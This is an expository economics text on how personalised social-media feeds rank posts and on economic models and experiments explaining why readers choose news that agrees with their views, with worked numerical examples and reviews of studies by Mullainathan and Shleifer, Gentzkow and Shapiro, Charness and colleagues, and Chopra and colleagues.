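# The welfare effects of personalised feeds and the demand for news that agrees with the reader

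## Personalised feeds and the problem of measuring what users want

A personalised feed is a list of items that an algorithm orders for each user by predicting, from past behaviour, how that user will respond to each item. Its predecessor, the chronological feed, shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the user follows. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, report that Facebook ranked its feed before Twitter did, Instagram gave up chronological order in 2016, and TikTok built its whole product around the algorithm. Companies rank their feeds because people spend more time on a ranked feed, and the companies sell advertising against that time.

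It is harder to say whether personalised feeds make people better off. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, the economist Aarushi Kalra (2025) writes that users value personalisation algorithms, yet seek out content that fits the biases they already hold. Kalra infers that users value personalisation because they used an Indian platform less when it replaced personalised feeds with random posts. The evidence that they seek out such content also comes from their behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since a feed that is good at finding what people like will be popular, and if people like posts that agree with them, it will find those. But if part of what the feed supplies is prejudice, its popularity may be poor evidence that it benefits its users.

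### How an algorithm orders a feed

The system gathers candidate posts, and a model predicts what the user would do with each one. A formula then combines the predictions for each post into a single score, and the post with the highest score goes at the top of the feed.

Facebook's owner, Meta, says the candidates for its feed are recent posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, minus any the company has flagged as breaking its rules. Facebook adds recommended posts from strangers, and advertisements, at the end. The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, includes strangers' posts from the start. According to X (2026), its candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search of posts across the platform. For the search, a model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

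Platforms next predict how a user will respond to each post. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, muting its author and reporting it. Meta feeds thousands of signals, from the time of day to how often a user comments on videos, into more than 100 prediction models. The Indian platform that Kalra studied works on the same principle but uses older mathematics. Its algorithm learns a set of preference weights for each user from past engagement and uses them to rank new posts every day. Most of the features behind those weights have no meaning a person could put into words.

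Last comes the score. X's formula is

Final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action),

where the sum runs over all the actions. Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Outsiders know this much because the company has published its code. When it first did so, still under the name Twitter, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that no major platform had ever released its engagement formula before. X published the code of its newer system on 20 January 2026, as the trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported, and updated it in May.

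An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Maya opposes a new tax and Tom supports it. Three posts are available to both: a mutual friend's wedding photographs, a column attacking the tax, and a neutral explainer of the tax. A click has a weight of 1, a share 5 and a block −20.

| User | Post | Click | Share | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Attacking column | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
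| Maya | Wedding photographs | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Maya | Neutral explainer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Tom | Wedding photographs | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Tom | Neutral explainer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Tom | Attacking column | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

For Maya, the column's sum is 0.40 + (5 × 0.10) − (20 × 0.01) = 0.70. Maya and Tom respond alike to the photographs and the explainer, but their different responses to the column are enough to put it first in one feed and last in the other. The calculation doesn't refer to politics, but the two feeds still differ politically because past clicks and shares reflect the readers' political differences.

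The weights matter as much as the predictions. If the company cuts the weight of a share from 5 to 1, the column's score in Maya's feed drops to 0.30, just below the photographs at 0.32, although Maya has not changed. If it ranks Tom's feed on clicks alone, the column rises above the explainer, since Tom is fairly likely to open it, perhaps because it annoys him. The company has to decide how much a share should count relative to a click, because Maya's tastes do not determine that.

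Personalised feeds also predict what users want from their past behaviour, but users can respond only to what the feed has shown them. Their clicks therefore record choices among posts that were selected partly on the basis of earlier clicks. Kalra mentions that the Indian platform ordinarily includes a small proportion of random posts in its feeds for this reason, so that it can keep learning what people like.

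### From use to value

All the actions in the table are engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. A café owner who counts customers and times how long they sit has engagement data, which is probably related to how good the coffee is but doesn't measure it directly.

Economists have good reason to rely on such data, because survey answers can be unreliable. A revealed preference is what a person is taken to want, judging by what they do. Someone who drives to work every day when the bus is cheaper is taken to prefer driving. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and the same driver may tell a survey that she would rather take the bus. Respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and Capozza and colleagues list other familiar problems: answers shift with the framing of the question and with what respondents think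 will sound good.

For news, the two kinds of evidence can conflict. Slant is the political leaning of an article or outlet on a left-right scale. For example, one newspaper may open its report on a rail strike with stranded passengers, and another with the drivers' pay. Slant also varies within outlets. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, whose work Capozza and colleagues review, scored the slant of nearly all the hard news that the 100 most-visited American outlets published online in 2019, and found that the outlet accounted for only about a third of the variation between articles. A feed that selects single articles can therefore give a reader like-minded content, meaning content whose slant matches the reader's views, even from a fairly mixed newspaper. But many people say they want something else when asked in the abstract. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the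 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 45% of respondents across 48 markets prefer news that does not take sides, more than twice the share who prefer news written from their own side.

Researchers also need a unit to measure whether a feed makes people better off, and they usually use consumer surplus, the value a user gets from a good beyond what it costs them. A commuter who would have paid £4 for a coffee and pays £3 has a surplus of £1. Social media mostly has no price, so researchers cannot infer the surplus from what people pay. Some instead ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. A gym member who would stay away for a month for £40 but not for £39 has a willingness to accept of £40.

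One argument infers a feed's value from how much people use it. People choose to open an app, and they have other things to do with an evening, so if they spend more of it on a personalised feed than they would on an unranked one, they must find the feed better than the alternatives. On this argument, the feed raises their surplus, and more use means more value. Kalra reasons in this way, arguing that the algorithm makes it easier for users to find posts they like and that they leave when the search becomes harder. This is a sensible first guess, because finding something good among thousands of options takes effort.

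Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Social Media*, supply a framework that shows how much the inference has to carry. In it the platform picks a set of posts xᵢ for each user i so as to maximise

Σ α(xᵢ) × tᵢ(xᵢ).

Here tᵢ is the time the user spends on the platform and α is the money the platform earns per unit of that time. For a service funded by advertising, α is the share of posts that are advertisements multiplied by their average price. The user, by contrast, divides time between the platform (tᵢ) and other activities (aᵢ) to maximise expected utility, uᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ; xᵢ). Utility, the economist's term for how well off a person is by that person's own standards, affects the platform's earnings only through tᵢ. It does so to some extent, since tᵢ is long-run time and dissatisfied users may eventually leave. But a feed can also hold people longer by being hard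 to stop using, and a better service can shorten a visit, as when someone finds a recipe in one minute instead of ten.

Meta acknowledges in its account of Facebook's ranking that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of a post's value. The company also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains a model to predict their answers. It groups its list of models by how often it uses them. The most frequently used group consists largely of predictions about clicking, sharing and viewing, while the prediction of whether a user will find a post worth their time is in the next group.

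### Where the inference can fail

Clicks and viewing time most plainly fail to measure what users want when users regret their choices. A viewer who watches one more episode at midnight and is exhausted at seven the next morning has suffered an internality, a harm from her own choice that she failed to take into account. News can tempt people in a similar way. Robertson and colleagues, in headline experiments that Capozza and colleagues review, found that each additional negative word raised the rate of clicking by 2.3%. A publisher who looks only at clicks would conclude that readers want gloomier news. Yet roughly four in ten respondents to the 2026 Digital News Report say they often or sometimes avoid the news, and avoiders are especially likely to blame its negativity and repetitiveness. The avoiders may not be the people who clicked, so the two findings do not prove regret, but they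 are consistent with impulsive clicking, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan have modelled formally.

Users make other choices without really deciding to, as when a video starts by itself or they keep following a page out of habit. Even an attentive reader chooses with limited information, because news is what economists call an experience good, whose quality the reader can judge only after reading it, and the feed has logged the click by then. Chen and Yang ran an experiment in China, also in the review by Capozza and colleagues, that shows how easily habit can be mistaken for taste. They gave university students temporary free access to the uncensored internet, and access alone barely changed how much foreign news the students read. Students who also received a brief encouragement to use the access developed a lasting demand. Anyone who had looked only at the first group would have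 concluded that Chinese students do not care for foreign news. Users may have nothing to regret in choices of this kind, but how much they use something is a poor guide to how much they value it, whether use is high or low.

Finally, a user may choose carefully and enjoy the result while harming someone else. An externality is a harm or benefit that a person's choice imposes on others. Every click on a ranked feed has a small externality, because it helps determine what the algorithm shows other people. The larger worry is the effect on people who don't use the platform at all. Capozza and colleagues cite work by Müller and Schwarz, who found that anti-refugee incidents rise with local Facebook use and fall during outages. Externalities can also be beneficial. Readers who paid for a newspaper used to fund reporting that kept local politicians honest, which benefited neighbours who never bought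 a copy. Even a good measure of what a feed is worth to its users will miss both kinds of effect.

### How much of a feed is news

Research on content that agrees with the user is mostly about politics and news, and many people now get news from social media. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 54% of respondents get news from social and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. This was the first time that social and video networks had ranked first. They are the main source of news for 30% of respondents, up from 22% five years earlier, and the only source for 12%.

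Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Consumption*, used software on the Android phones of several thousand Americans that checked the screen every three seconds for more than 500 election-related keywords, such as "ballot" and the names of politicians. In the two months before the 2024 presidential election, the median person saw such words for about 21 seconds a day, or 0.1% of roughly five and a half hours on the phone. Experts surveyed by the researchers had guessed a median of 45 minutes a day. Celebrities' names appeared 9.6 times as often as politicians' names. The 0.1% figure covers all phone use rather than any one feed, and X and Reddit carried proportionately more election content than Facebook or TikTok.

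Keyword counts miss some political content, such as wordless memes, and the sample came from users of one app. But the count also includes many false positives, and the gap between 21 seconds and 45 minutes is wide enough that even a large error would not close it. The phone records are consistent with the survey, because the Reuters Institute counts people who get any news from a source, and a few headlines between videos are enough. News apps supplied hardly any of the election content people saw, about one second for every 35 on social media apps. Social media, music and video apps together accounted for a little under half of the total. Exposure also varied widely, from around 2 seconds a day at the 10th percentile to 114 at the 90th.

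This bears on Kalra's puzzle. A personalised feed mostly matches the typical user with entertainment, friends and hobbies, and use may fall after a company switches the algorithm off because users lose those matches. The posts that make users value personalisation could therefore be largely different from the posts that appeal to their taste for like-minded content. Even a correct estimate of what a whole feed is worth would not show whether the slanted column at the top of Maya's feed did her any good.

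## Economic models of why readers choose news that agrees with them

Economists have modelled three reasons Maya might open the column attacking the tax. She may simply enjoy reading that she is right, she may want the truth and think that writers who agree with her are more likely to have it, or she may have a vote to cast and find advice from her own side the most useful. All three models predict that she will choose like-minded content, but they differ on whether she gains from it.

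Slant can come from the politics of owners and journalists as well as from the tastes of readers. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) surveys the theory on both. Readers seem to matter more, at least for American daily newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) estimate that consumer tastes account for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and Capozza and colleagues report that the owner's identity explains far less.

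### A taste for agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can confirm them without printing anything false. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one, and quotes an economist who blames the government. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percentage points, and quotes an optimistic strategist from an investment bank. Both stories are true, but a reader who saw only one would get an incomplete account.

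In the model, a newspaper receives data d, adds a slant s, and prints the report n = d + s. A reader who already holds the belief b gets utility

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P.

Here ū is the value of reading the news at all and P is the newspaper's price. The term χs² is the utility readers lose to slant, which they dislike because they have to work out what really happened. The term φ(n − b)² is the discomfort of reading something that contradicts their beliefs. φ therefore measures the strength of belief confirmation, the pleasure of reading what agrees with one's views, as distinct from a wish for accuracy. Because both terms are squared, a large slant or contradiction lowers the reader's utility much more than a small one.

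To find the report a reader likes best, replace n with d + s, differentiate with respect to s and set the result to zero. This gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, and therefore

s = φ(b − d) / (χ + φ)  and  n = (χd + φb) / (χ + φ).

The favourite report is a weighted average of the facts and the reader's belief. If φ is zero, the reader wants the facts alone.

Suppose Maya believes the tax will eliminate 10,000 jobs, while the data indicate 2,000. She minds slant three times as much as contradiction, so χ = 3 and φ = 1. In thousands of jobs, her preferred report is (3 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 4. Reading the plain facts would lower her utility by (2 − 10)² = 64, and a report that repeated her belief would lower it by 3 × 8² = 192 because of its slant. The report of 4,000 jobs lowers it by 3 × 2² + (4 − 10)² = 48, the smallest possible loss. Tom, who expects no job losses, would prefer a report of 1,500.

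Slant appears in this model even when the reader's belief is right on average, because the data in any given week can still differ from that belief and she dislikes changing her mind.

Mullainathan and Shleifer support their assumption that readers have a taste for agreement with psychological research showing that people remember facts better when they agree with them and find facts less credible when they don't. The memory finding fits their model reasonably well, but the credibility finding supports it less clearly, because a reader who finds contrary news hard to believe may have no taste for agreement.

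### Trust in an unfamiliar source

*Media Bias and Reputation*, a 2006 paper by Gentzkow and Shapiro, models readers who want only accuracy. They don't know how good an outlet is, so they have to judge it by what it publishes.

Suppose that Maya puts the chance that the tax will cost jobs at 0.7. She comes across an unfamiliar news site and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it is perfectly accurate. Otherwise, she assumes, it might as well be tossing a coin. Before reading, she can work out how likely each report is:

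| The site reports that the tax | Site is accurate | Site is guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| will cost jobs | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.60 |
| will not cost jobs | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

She then revises her trust in the site using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The probability that the site is accurate rises from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58 if it agrees with her, and falls to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 if it disagrees. Tom, whose prior is 0.3, would revise his trust in the opposite direction after reading the same article.

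Both readers can trust a site more for agreeing with them without being vain or stubborn. Maya thinks the tax will probably cost jobs, and an accurate site is more likely to report what is true, so a report of job losses makes her trust the site more. If the site instead denies that the tax will cost jobs, she trusts it less, but she still lowers her estimate of the probability of job losses from 0.7 to 0.44.

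If the site cares about its reputation, it has a reason to misreport what it finds. Suppose its reporters find that the tax is harmless. Publishing this will lower Maya's opinion of the site, and publishing the opposite will raise it. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that outlets in this position slant their reports towards what readers already believe, and that this can leave everyone worse off, including the readers.

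Slant of this kind depends on readers not finding out the truth. Suppose official figures on jobs appear a year later. An accurate site's report will match them, while a guessing site's report will match them half the time. If the report proves correct, both Maya and Tom will put the chance that the site is accurate at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67, and if it proves wrong, at zero. Their priors on the issue no longer affect the calculation, so an outlet has much less to gain from slanting its reports towards their views. There should therefore be less slant in reports about who will win an election next week than in reports about what a tax will do over twenty years.

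### Advice for a decision

Calvert (1985) showed that a rational person may prefer a biased adviser even if biased advice is no cheaper and the person does not value bias for its own sake. Suen (2004) explains this preference in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*. Someone who strongly favours one action should abandon it only on strong evidence, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight evidence is little use to them.

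The argument applies to advice that is less detailed than the evidence behind it, such as a newspaper's endorsement. Suppose Maya must vote on the tax in a referendum. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it is harmful and a 0.3 chance that it is beneficial, and she wants to vote for it only if it is beneficial. Three newspapers study the same evidence, which comes in four strengths, and each prints only a recommendation.

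| Evidence | Chance if harmful | Chance if beneficial | Neutral paper | Anti-tax paper | Pro-tax paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against the tax | 0.50 | 0.10 | Against | Against | Against |
| Weakly against | 0.25 | 0.15 | Against | Against | For |
| Weakly for | 0.15 | 0.25 | For | Against | For |
| Strongly for | 0.10 | 0.50 | For | For | For |

Without any news, Maya votes against the tax and expects to be right 70% of the time. If she follows the neutral paper, which is right 75% of the time whether the tax is harmful or beneficial, she expects to be right 75% of the time. The anti-tax paper recommends the right vote in 90% of cases where the tax is harmful and 50% of cases where it is beneficial, so if she follows it she expects to be right 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78).

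The pro-tax newspaper is useless to her because she votes against the tax whatever it prints. It recommends the tax so readily that, even when it does, she thinks harm is more likely than benefit, by 0.35 to 0.27.

The anti-tax paper is useful to Maya only when it surprises her. It usually recommends the vote she would have cast anyway, but when it supports the tax, the evidence must be strong, and she switches her vote. She votes as she would have if she had read all the evidence herself, because weak evidence for the tax would not have changed her mind. Gentzkow and colleagues call this delegation, meaning that the reader hands the decision to the outlet whose standards are closest to her own. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the same logic to foreign policy, where a leader learns a lot when an adviser known to favour a policy warns against it.

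Suen's main concern is a side effect of delegation on beliefs. Suppose the evidence is weakly in favour of the tax. Maya reads the anti-tax paper, which recommends voting against it, and her estimate of the probability that the tax is harmful rises from 0.70 to 0.81. Tom reads the pro-tax paper, and his estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.19. If both had read the evidence itself, their estimates would have been 0.58 and 0.20. The gap between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.62, even though each chose the most useful source available and reasoned correctly. Suen finds that learning takes longer when people choose advisers this way, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

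### What competition does to slant

Competition is a good remedy for slant that comes from owners. Gentzkow and colleagues consider two outlets that both want to push readers to the left. Either could win the whole audience by being slightly less slanted than the other, so both keep reducing their slant until none remains. Competition works differently when readers want slant.

Mullainathan and Shleifer first model readers who all share the same belief, as they might about a foreign country or a disliked group of criminals. A single newspaper prints the report these readers like best and sets its price high enough to leave them no consumer surplus. When a rival enters, readers gain because the price falls to zero, but the slant stays the same, so the news is no more accurate.

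If readers disagree, competition can make individual newspapers more slanted. A monopolist that serves everyone slants towards the middle, but two rivals move to opposite sides, further out than their most extreme readers. They do this because similar newspapers have to compete hard on price for the readers in between, while newspapers far apart can both charge more.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a newspaper can earn more by slanting its news further. In an example where readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and χ = φ = 1, one newspaper initially slants towards each end. Each charges 2 and sells to half the readers, so it earns 1.00 per reader in the market. If the left-hand newspaper moves out to −1.5, its share drops to 46%, but its price rises to 2.29 and its earnings to 1.05. The right-hand newspaper has the same incentive, and they settle at −1.5 and 1.5, where each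 charges 3.

This result depends heavily on newspapers competing on price, and social media feeds are mostly free. Gentzkow and colleagues discuss a model by Chan and Suen in which two outlets that don't charge readers take the same position. The two-newspaper model also doesn't fit a company that can show every user something different very well. A closer analogy is a case Mullainathan and Shleifer mention in passing, a monopolist that owns two newspapers. It would slant each one to suit its audience, but it would have no reason to go beyond the most extreme readers, since it has no price war to avoid. A personalised feed would be like a monopolist with one edition per reader, and each user would get their favourite report from the formula above, 4,000 jobs for Maya and 1,500 for Tom.

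Mullainathan and Shleifer are more hopeful about what they call the conscientious reader, who reads everything. They assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out. If one newspaper omits the bad news about a president and its rival omits the good news, anyone who reads both gets all the facts. In their example, the Monica Lewinsky affair, the left-wing press collected whatever excused President Clinton and the right-wing press whatever incriminated him. This works only if the two sides slant in opposite directions, so disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does. Readers must also be able to get the other side's news, and they can't easily see someone else's personalised feed the way they can buy another newspaper at a kiosk.

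Gentzkow and Shapiro found that when readers are trying to judge quality, competition between separately owned outlets can reduce slant, because it helps readers discover which reports were false. Capozza and colleagues therefore conclude that the effect of cheaper entry online depends on whether readers value accuracy and can check it.

If readers want advice for a decision, more outlets give them a better chance of finding one with standards like their own. Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish filtering, in which an outlet selects or summarises facts, from distortion, in which it misreports or needlessly withholds them. When American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003, Fox News mentioned the capture of eight Iraqis, *The New York Times* mentioned the anger of local people, and Al Jazeera mentioned the civilian bodies in the hospital. This was filtering, and different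 readers could have good reasons to prefer different selections. Distortion makes a report less informative, so no one who reads for advice would choose it, but readers with a taste for agreement might if they enjoy the slant more than they miss the information.

### What a reader gains from a more like-minded feed

People may choose like-minded news because they enjoy it or because they infer that it is of higher quality. Capozza and colleagues write that these two leading explanations have opposite implications for welfare.

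If Maya has a taste for agreement, some slant makes her better off by her own standards. Moving from the plain facts to a report of 4,000 jobs cuts her loss from 64 to 48. But at 6,000 jobs her loss is back to 64, and beyond that she would be better off with no slant. A feed that pushed every story as far as her beliefs would therefore slant the news far too much, even by her own standards. The calculation also counts only Maya's utility, which omits an externality. If slanted news leads her to vote for worse policies, most of the harm falls on other people.

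If the reader is trying to judge quality, like-minded news makes her trust a source more without making the source any better. Suppose the feed shows her only the stories from the unfamiliar site that agree with her, each on a separate question where her prior is 0.7. After five stories she will think the site has a 0.84 chance of being accurate, and after ten, 0.97. She would be right if the stories were a representative sample of the site's work. But the feed chose them because they agreed with her, so they are no evidence of accuracy, and they will mislead her unless she allows for that. She would be better off with a feed that ranked sources by how often they had been right.

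If she wants advice for a decision, whether a like-minded paper serves her well depends on why she leans against the tax. If she cares more about avoiding a harmful tax than about getting a beneficial one, she is right to demand strong evidence before voting for it, and the like-minded paper serves her well. But she may instead lean against the tax because her prior is wrong. Suppose the tax is actually as likely to be beneficial as harmful. If she follows the anti-tax paper, she will be right 70% of the time, not the 78% she expects. If she followed the neutral paper, she would be right 75% of the time.

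Even then, like-minded news might be good for readers as a group, because it may attract people who would otherwise read nothing. Gentzkow and colleagues write the change in welfare, when two slanted outlets replace a neutral one, as the sum of an audience effect and an information effect:

(π − 0.5) × (G₂ − G₁) + (σ − π) × G₂.

Here π is the chance that a reader of neutral news acts correctly, σ is the same chance for a reader of like-minded news, and G₁ and G₂ are the shares of people who read the news before and after the change. People who read nothing are right half the time. In the referendum, π = 0.75 and σ = 0.70. If 60% of people read the neutral paper and like-minded papers raise readership to 80%, the audience effect is +0.05 and the information effect is −0.04, so people make slightly better decisions overall. If readership reaches only 70%, the sum is −0.01 and they make slightly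 worse ones. A personalised feed could improve or worsen decisions, depending on how many of its users would otherwise have read the news.

The argument for delegation applies to like-minded sources, but a feed selects individual articles. The anti-tax paper is valuable to Maya because it occasionally supports the tax. A feed that predicts her clicks may well learn that she rarely opens those articles and stop showing them to her. She would then see the paper only when it agrees with her, so she would never have a reason to change her vote. By her own reckoning, she would be right 70% of the time, the same as if she had read nothing.

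### Telling the models apart

Researchers can seldom distinguish these motives using records of what people read or watch. After the Italian election of 2001, public television shifted to the right. Durante and Knight, whose study Capozza and colleagues review, found that right-leaning viewers then watched more public television, while some left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that the left still controlled. Viewers could have done this if they had a taste for agreement, if they trusted a channel more when it matched their priors, or if they wanted advice from someone with standards like theirs. All three models also assume that readers choose their sources, but some may have drifted into them.

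Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) point out in *The Demand for News* that theories based on belief confirmation often predict the same behaviour as rational learning about the quality of sources, and that researchers usually can't observe what readers believe about an outlet. This makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Asking people which outlets they trust doesn't solve the problem, because someone who reads a newspaper for pleasure may also have persuaded herself that it is reliable. High trust in like-minded outlets could therefore be a cause or a result of reading them.

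The models' predictions differ when researchers control what readers know. Suppose readers learn that a newspaper had two facts, one favourable to each party, and printed only one. Readers who value only accuracy should lose interest in the newspaper whichever fact it left out, while readers with a taste for agreement should lose much less interest if the missing fact was unwelcome to them. Chopra and colleagues built an experiment on this difference, though they acknowledge that delegation could in theory produce the same pattern.

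Another test is to look at questions where the truth soon comes out. If Maya favours like-minded outlets only because she can't judge their quality, her preference should fade on these questions, whereas a taste for agreement would have no reason to fade. Looking for cases where nothing is at stake is a less clear way to identify delegation, because in Gentzkow and colleagues' version of the model the decision may be as small as what to claim at a cocktail party, and readers may also care about accurate beliefs for their own sake.

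A laboratory experiment can remove two of the motives. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had people choose between sources of information about an abstract state, about which nobody has political feelings, and showed them each source's bias so that they didn't have to guess how reliable it was. In some problems the sources were biased by commission, meaning they could send a false signal, and in others by omission, meaning they could fail to send a signal that would have revealed the state.

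The difference matters because the most useful source is not always the like-minded one. In the referendum, the newspapers' recommendations could be wrong, and Maya did best with the anti-tax paper. Now suppose that two websites publish only conclusive proof, and publish nothing when they have none. The anti-tax site publishes proof in 70% of cases where the tax is harmful but only 30% of cases where it is beneficial, and the pro-tax site does the reverse. With her prior of 0.7, Maya would vote correctly 79% of the time if she read the anti-tax site and 91% of the time if she read the pro-tax site. She already expects the tax to be harmful, so she gains more from the site that is more likely to publish proof when the tax is beneficial. She would still pick the anti-tax site if she had a taste for agreement, but would switch to the pro-tax site if she wanted useful advice.

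## Experiments in which people choose between slanted news sources

Many people fail to switch sources, even when they are only guessing the colour of a ball. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, told 344 people in a university laboratory how many of the 20 balls in an urn were green and how many orange. Participants guessed the colour of one ball drawn at random and could win $10 if they were right. Before each guess, they picked one of two computerised advisers, one biased towards green and the other towards orange.

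In six of the problems, the advisers could stay silent, with the same probabilities as the two tax websites, so the like-minded adviser was again the worse choice. In six more, the advisers could send false signals, and the like-minded adviser was the better choice, giving a 91% chance of being right, compared with 79% for the other adviser. Someone who always chose the better adviser would therefore consult the like-minded one in half of the problems.

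Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when the advisers could send false signals, but only 52% of the time when they could stay silent, which is barely better than chance. They understood the task, because they chose correctly 89% of the time in two extra problems where one adviser was plainly more informative. Charness and colleagues then looked for a rule that explained each person's 12 choices, with up to two exceptions, and found one for 70% of participants. Of these, 35% chose optimally, 35% always chose the like-minded adviser, and 17% always chose the adviser biased against their prior. The rest preferred whichever adviser was more likely to give a conclusive signal.

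Participants who chose the better adviser improved on their prior guess about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one. Charness and colleagues estimate that people who always sought confirmation achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and would have achieved 77% if they had always had the better adviser.

The design ruled out political taste and doubts about the advisers' reliability as explanations for these choices. Many participants wrote thoughtful but mistaken explanations of why their rule was good, and those who did badly on a cognitive test were more likely to use a poor rule. In the published article, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) again report strong evidence of confirmation-seeking and weaker evidence of its opposite.

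People therefore also choose like-minded sources by mistake, which brings them no benefit. But these mistakes add little like-minded choice overall. Across the 12 problems, participants picked the like-minded adviser about 56% of the time, only six percentage points more than a perfect chooser would, because people who wrongly avoided agreement partly offset those who wrongly sought it. The effect is concentrated in the roughly one quarter of participants who sought confirmation nearly every time. Other errors have little to do with agreement. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found that when one source was more reliable than the other, people tended to consult it even when their prior beliefs leaned so far to one side that the less reliable source would have been more useful.

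### A newspaper that leaves out a fact

To find out whether voters also want news that agrees with them, Chopra and colleagues ran their omitted-facts test on a real newspaper, the *Boston Herald*. About 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump took part in the two main experiments in late 2021, and follow-up experiments brought the total to over 7,000.

One experiment concerned a bill to raise the minimum wage to $15. The Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, had predicted that it would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which helped the Democrats' case, and cut employment by 1.4 million jobs, which helped the Republicans'. The *Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another, four days later, that gave both figures. Chopra and colleagues told half of the participants about the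 one-sided article and half about the balanced one, without using the word "bias". They did the same in the other experiment with a Republican healthcare plan. The one-sided article on that plan reported that over 20 million more people would be uninsured, but left out that the federal deficit would fall by over $100 billion.

Participants then decided whether to receive a weekly newsletter with the *Herald*'s top three articles on economic policy for a month. Afterwards they rated its accuracy and political bias. The table compares people who learned of a one-sided article with people who learned of a balanced one. It gives changes in beliefs in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

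| Voters | Direction of the one-sided article | Believed accuracy | Believed slant towards own side | Sign-ups after balanced article | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | −0.85 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | +0.31 | 18.9% | −2.6 points |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | −0.27 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | +0.49 | 16.2% | +0.5 points |

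Both groups cut their demand when the paper left out a fact that helped their side. When it left out a fact that helped the other side, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Concern for accuracy alone would have lowered demand in both cases, and a taste for agreement alone would have raised it when the paper slanted their way, so neither can explain their choices by itself. Chopra and colleagues conclude that readers trade off accuracy against agreement.

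The evidence is much stronger for Biden voters than for Trump voters. Biden voters thought the newsletter much less accurate after either one-sided article, but their demand fell sharply only when the slant was hostile. If their demand had fallen in proportion to the drop in perceived accuracy, friendly slant would have reduced sign-ups by about 6.9 points, slightly more than the largest fall within the 95% confidence interval. Trump voters hardly changed their view of the newsletter's accuracy when the slant was friendly. On the same rough calculation, concern for accuracy alone would have reduced their sign-ups by about 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error. Their response to hostile slant is also less certain, because it is significant at the 5% level only with statistical controls for age, education and other characteristics.

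### From sign-ups to weights

Chopra and colleagues estimate how much each motive counts with a model in which a person signs up if

ū + αs + βb + ε ≥ 0.

Here s is how accurate the person thinks the newsletter is, b is how far they think it slants towards their own side, ū is its general appeal, and ε covers individual differences in taste. The weights α and β measure how strongly people respond to accuracy and to agreement.

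People may call a newspaper accurate just because they like it, so Chopra and colleagues use only the changes in belief caused by their random assignment. They can separate the weights on s and b because one-sided articles lowered s in every group, but raised b in some groups and lowered it in others.

The estimates for the whole sample are α = 0.24 for accuracy and β = 0.35 for slant. When Biden voters learn of the left-slanted article, the loss of accuracy lowers the newsletter's appeal by 0.24 × 0.72 = 0.17 and the friendlier slant raises it by 0.35 × 0.31 = 0.11, so they are almost as likely to sign up as before. When they learn of the right-slanted article, the loss of accuracy and the less friendly slant both lower the newsletter's appeal, by a total of 0.51.

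Accuracy's estimated share of the total weight on accuracy and agreement, α / (α + β), is 0.41. Chopra and colleagues describe the two weights as about equal because they cannot statistically distinguish this share from one half. But the standard error is 0.11, so the data are consistent with shares from about 0.19 to 0.63. For Trump voters alone, the estimates are too imprecise to establish that either motive matters. In a comparison they had not planned, Chopra and colleagues found that Biden voters without a college degree gave nearly all the weight to agreement, while those with a degree weighted accuracy and agreement more evenly.

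Equal weights mean that a one-standard-deviation increase in believed accuracy has about the same effect on sign-ups as a one-standard-deviation increase in believed friendliness. They don't mean that half of all news reading is for pleasure. If most people rated the *Herald* similarly for accuracy, a standard deviation would be a small change, and α could be small even though readers cared a lot about accuracy.

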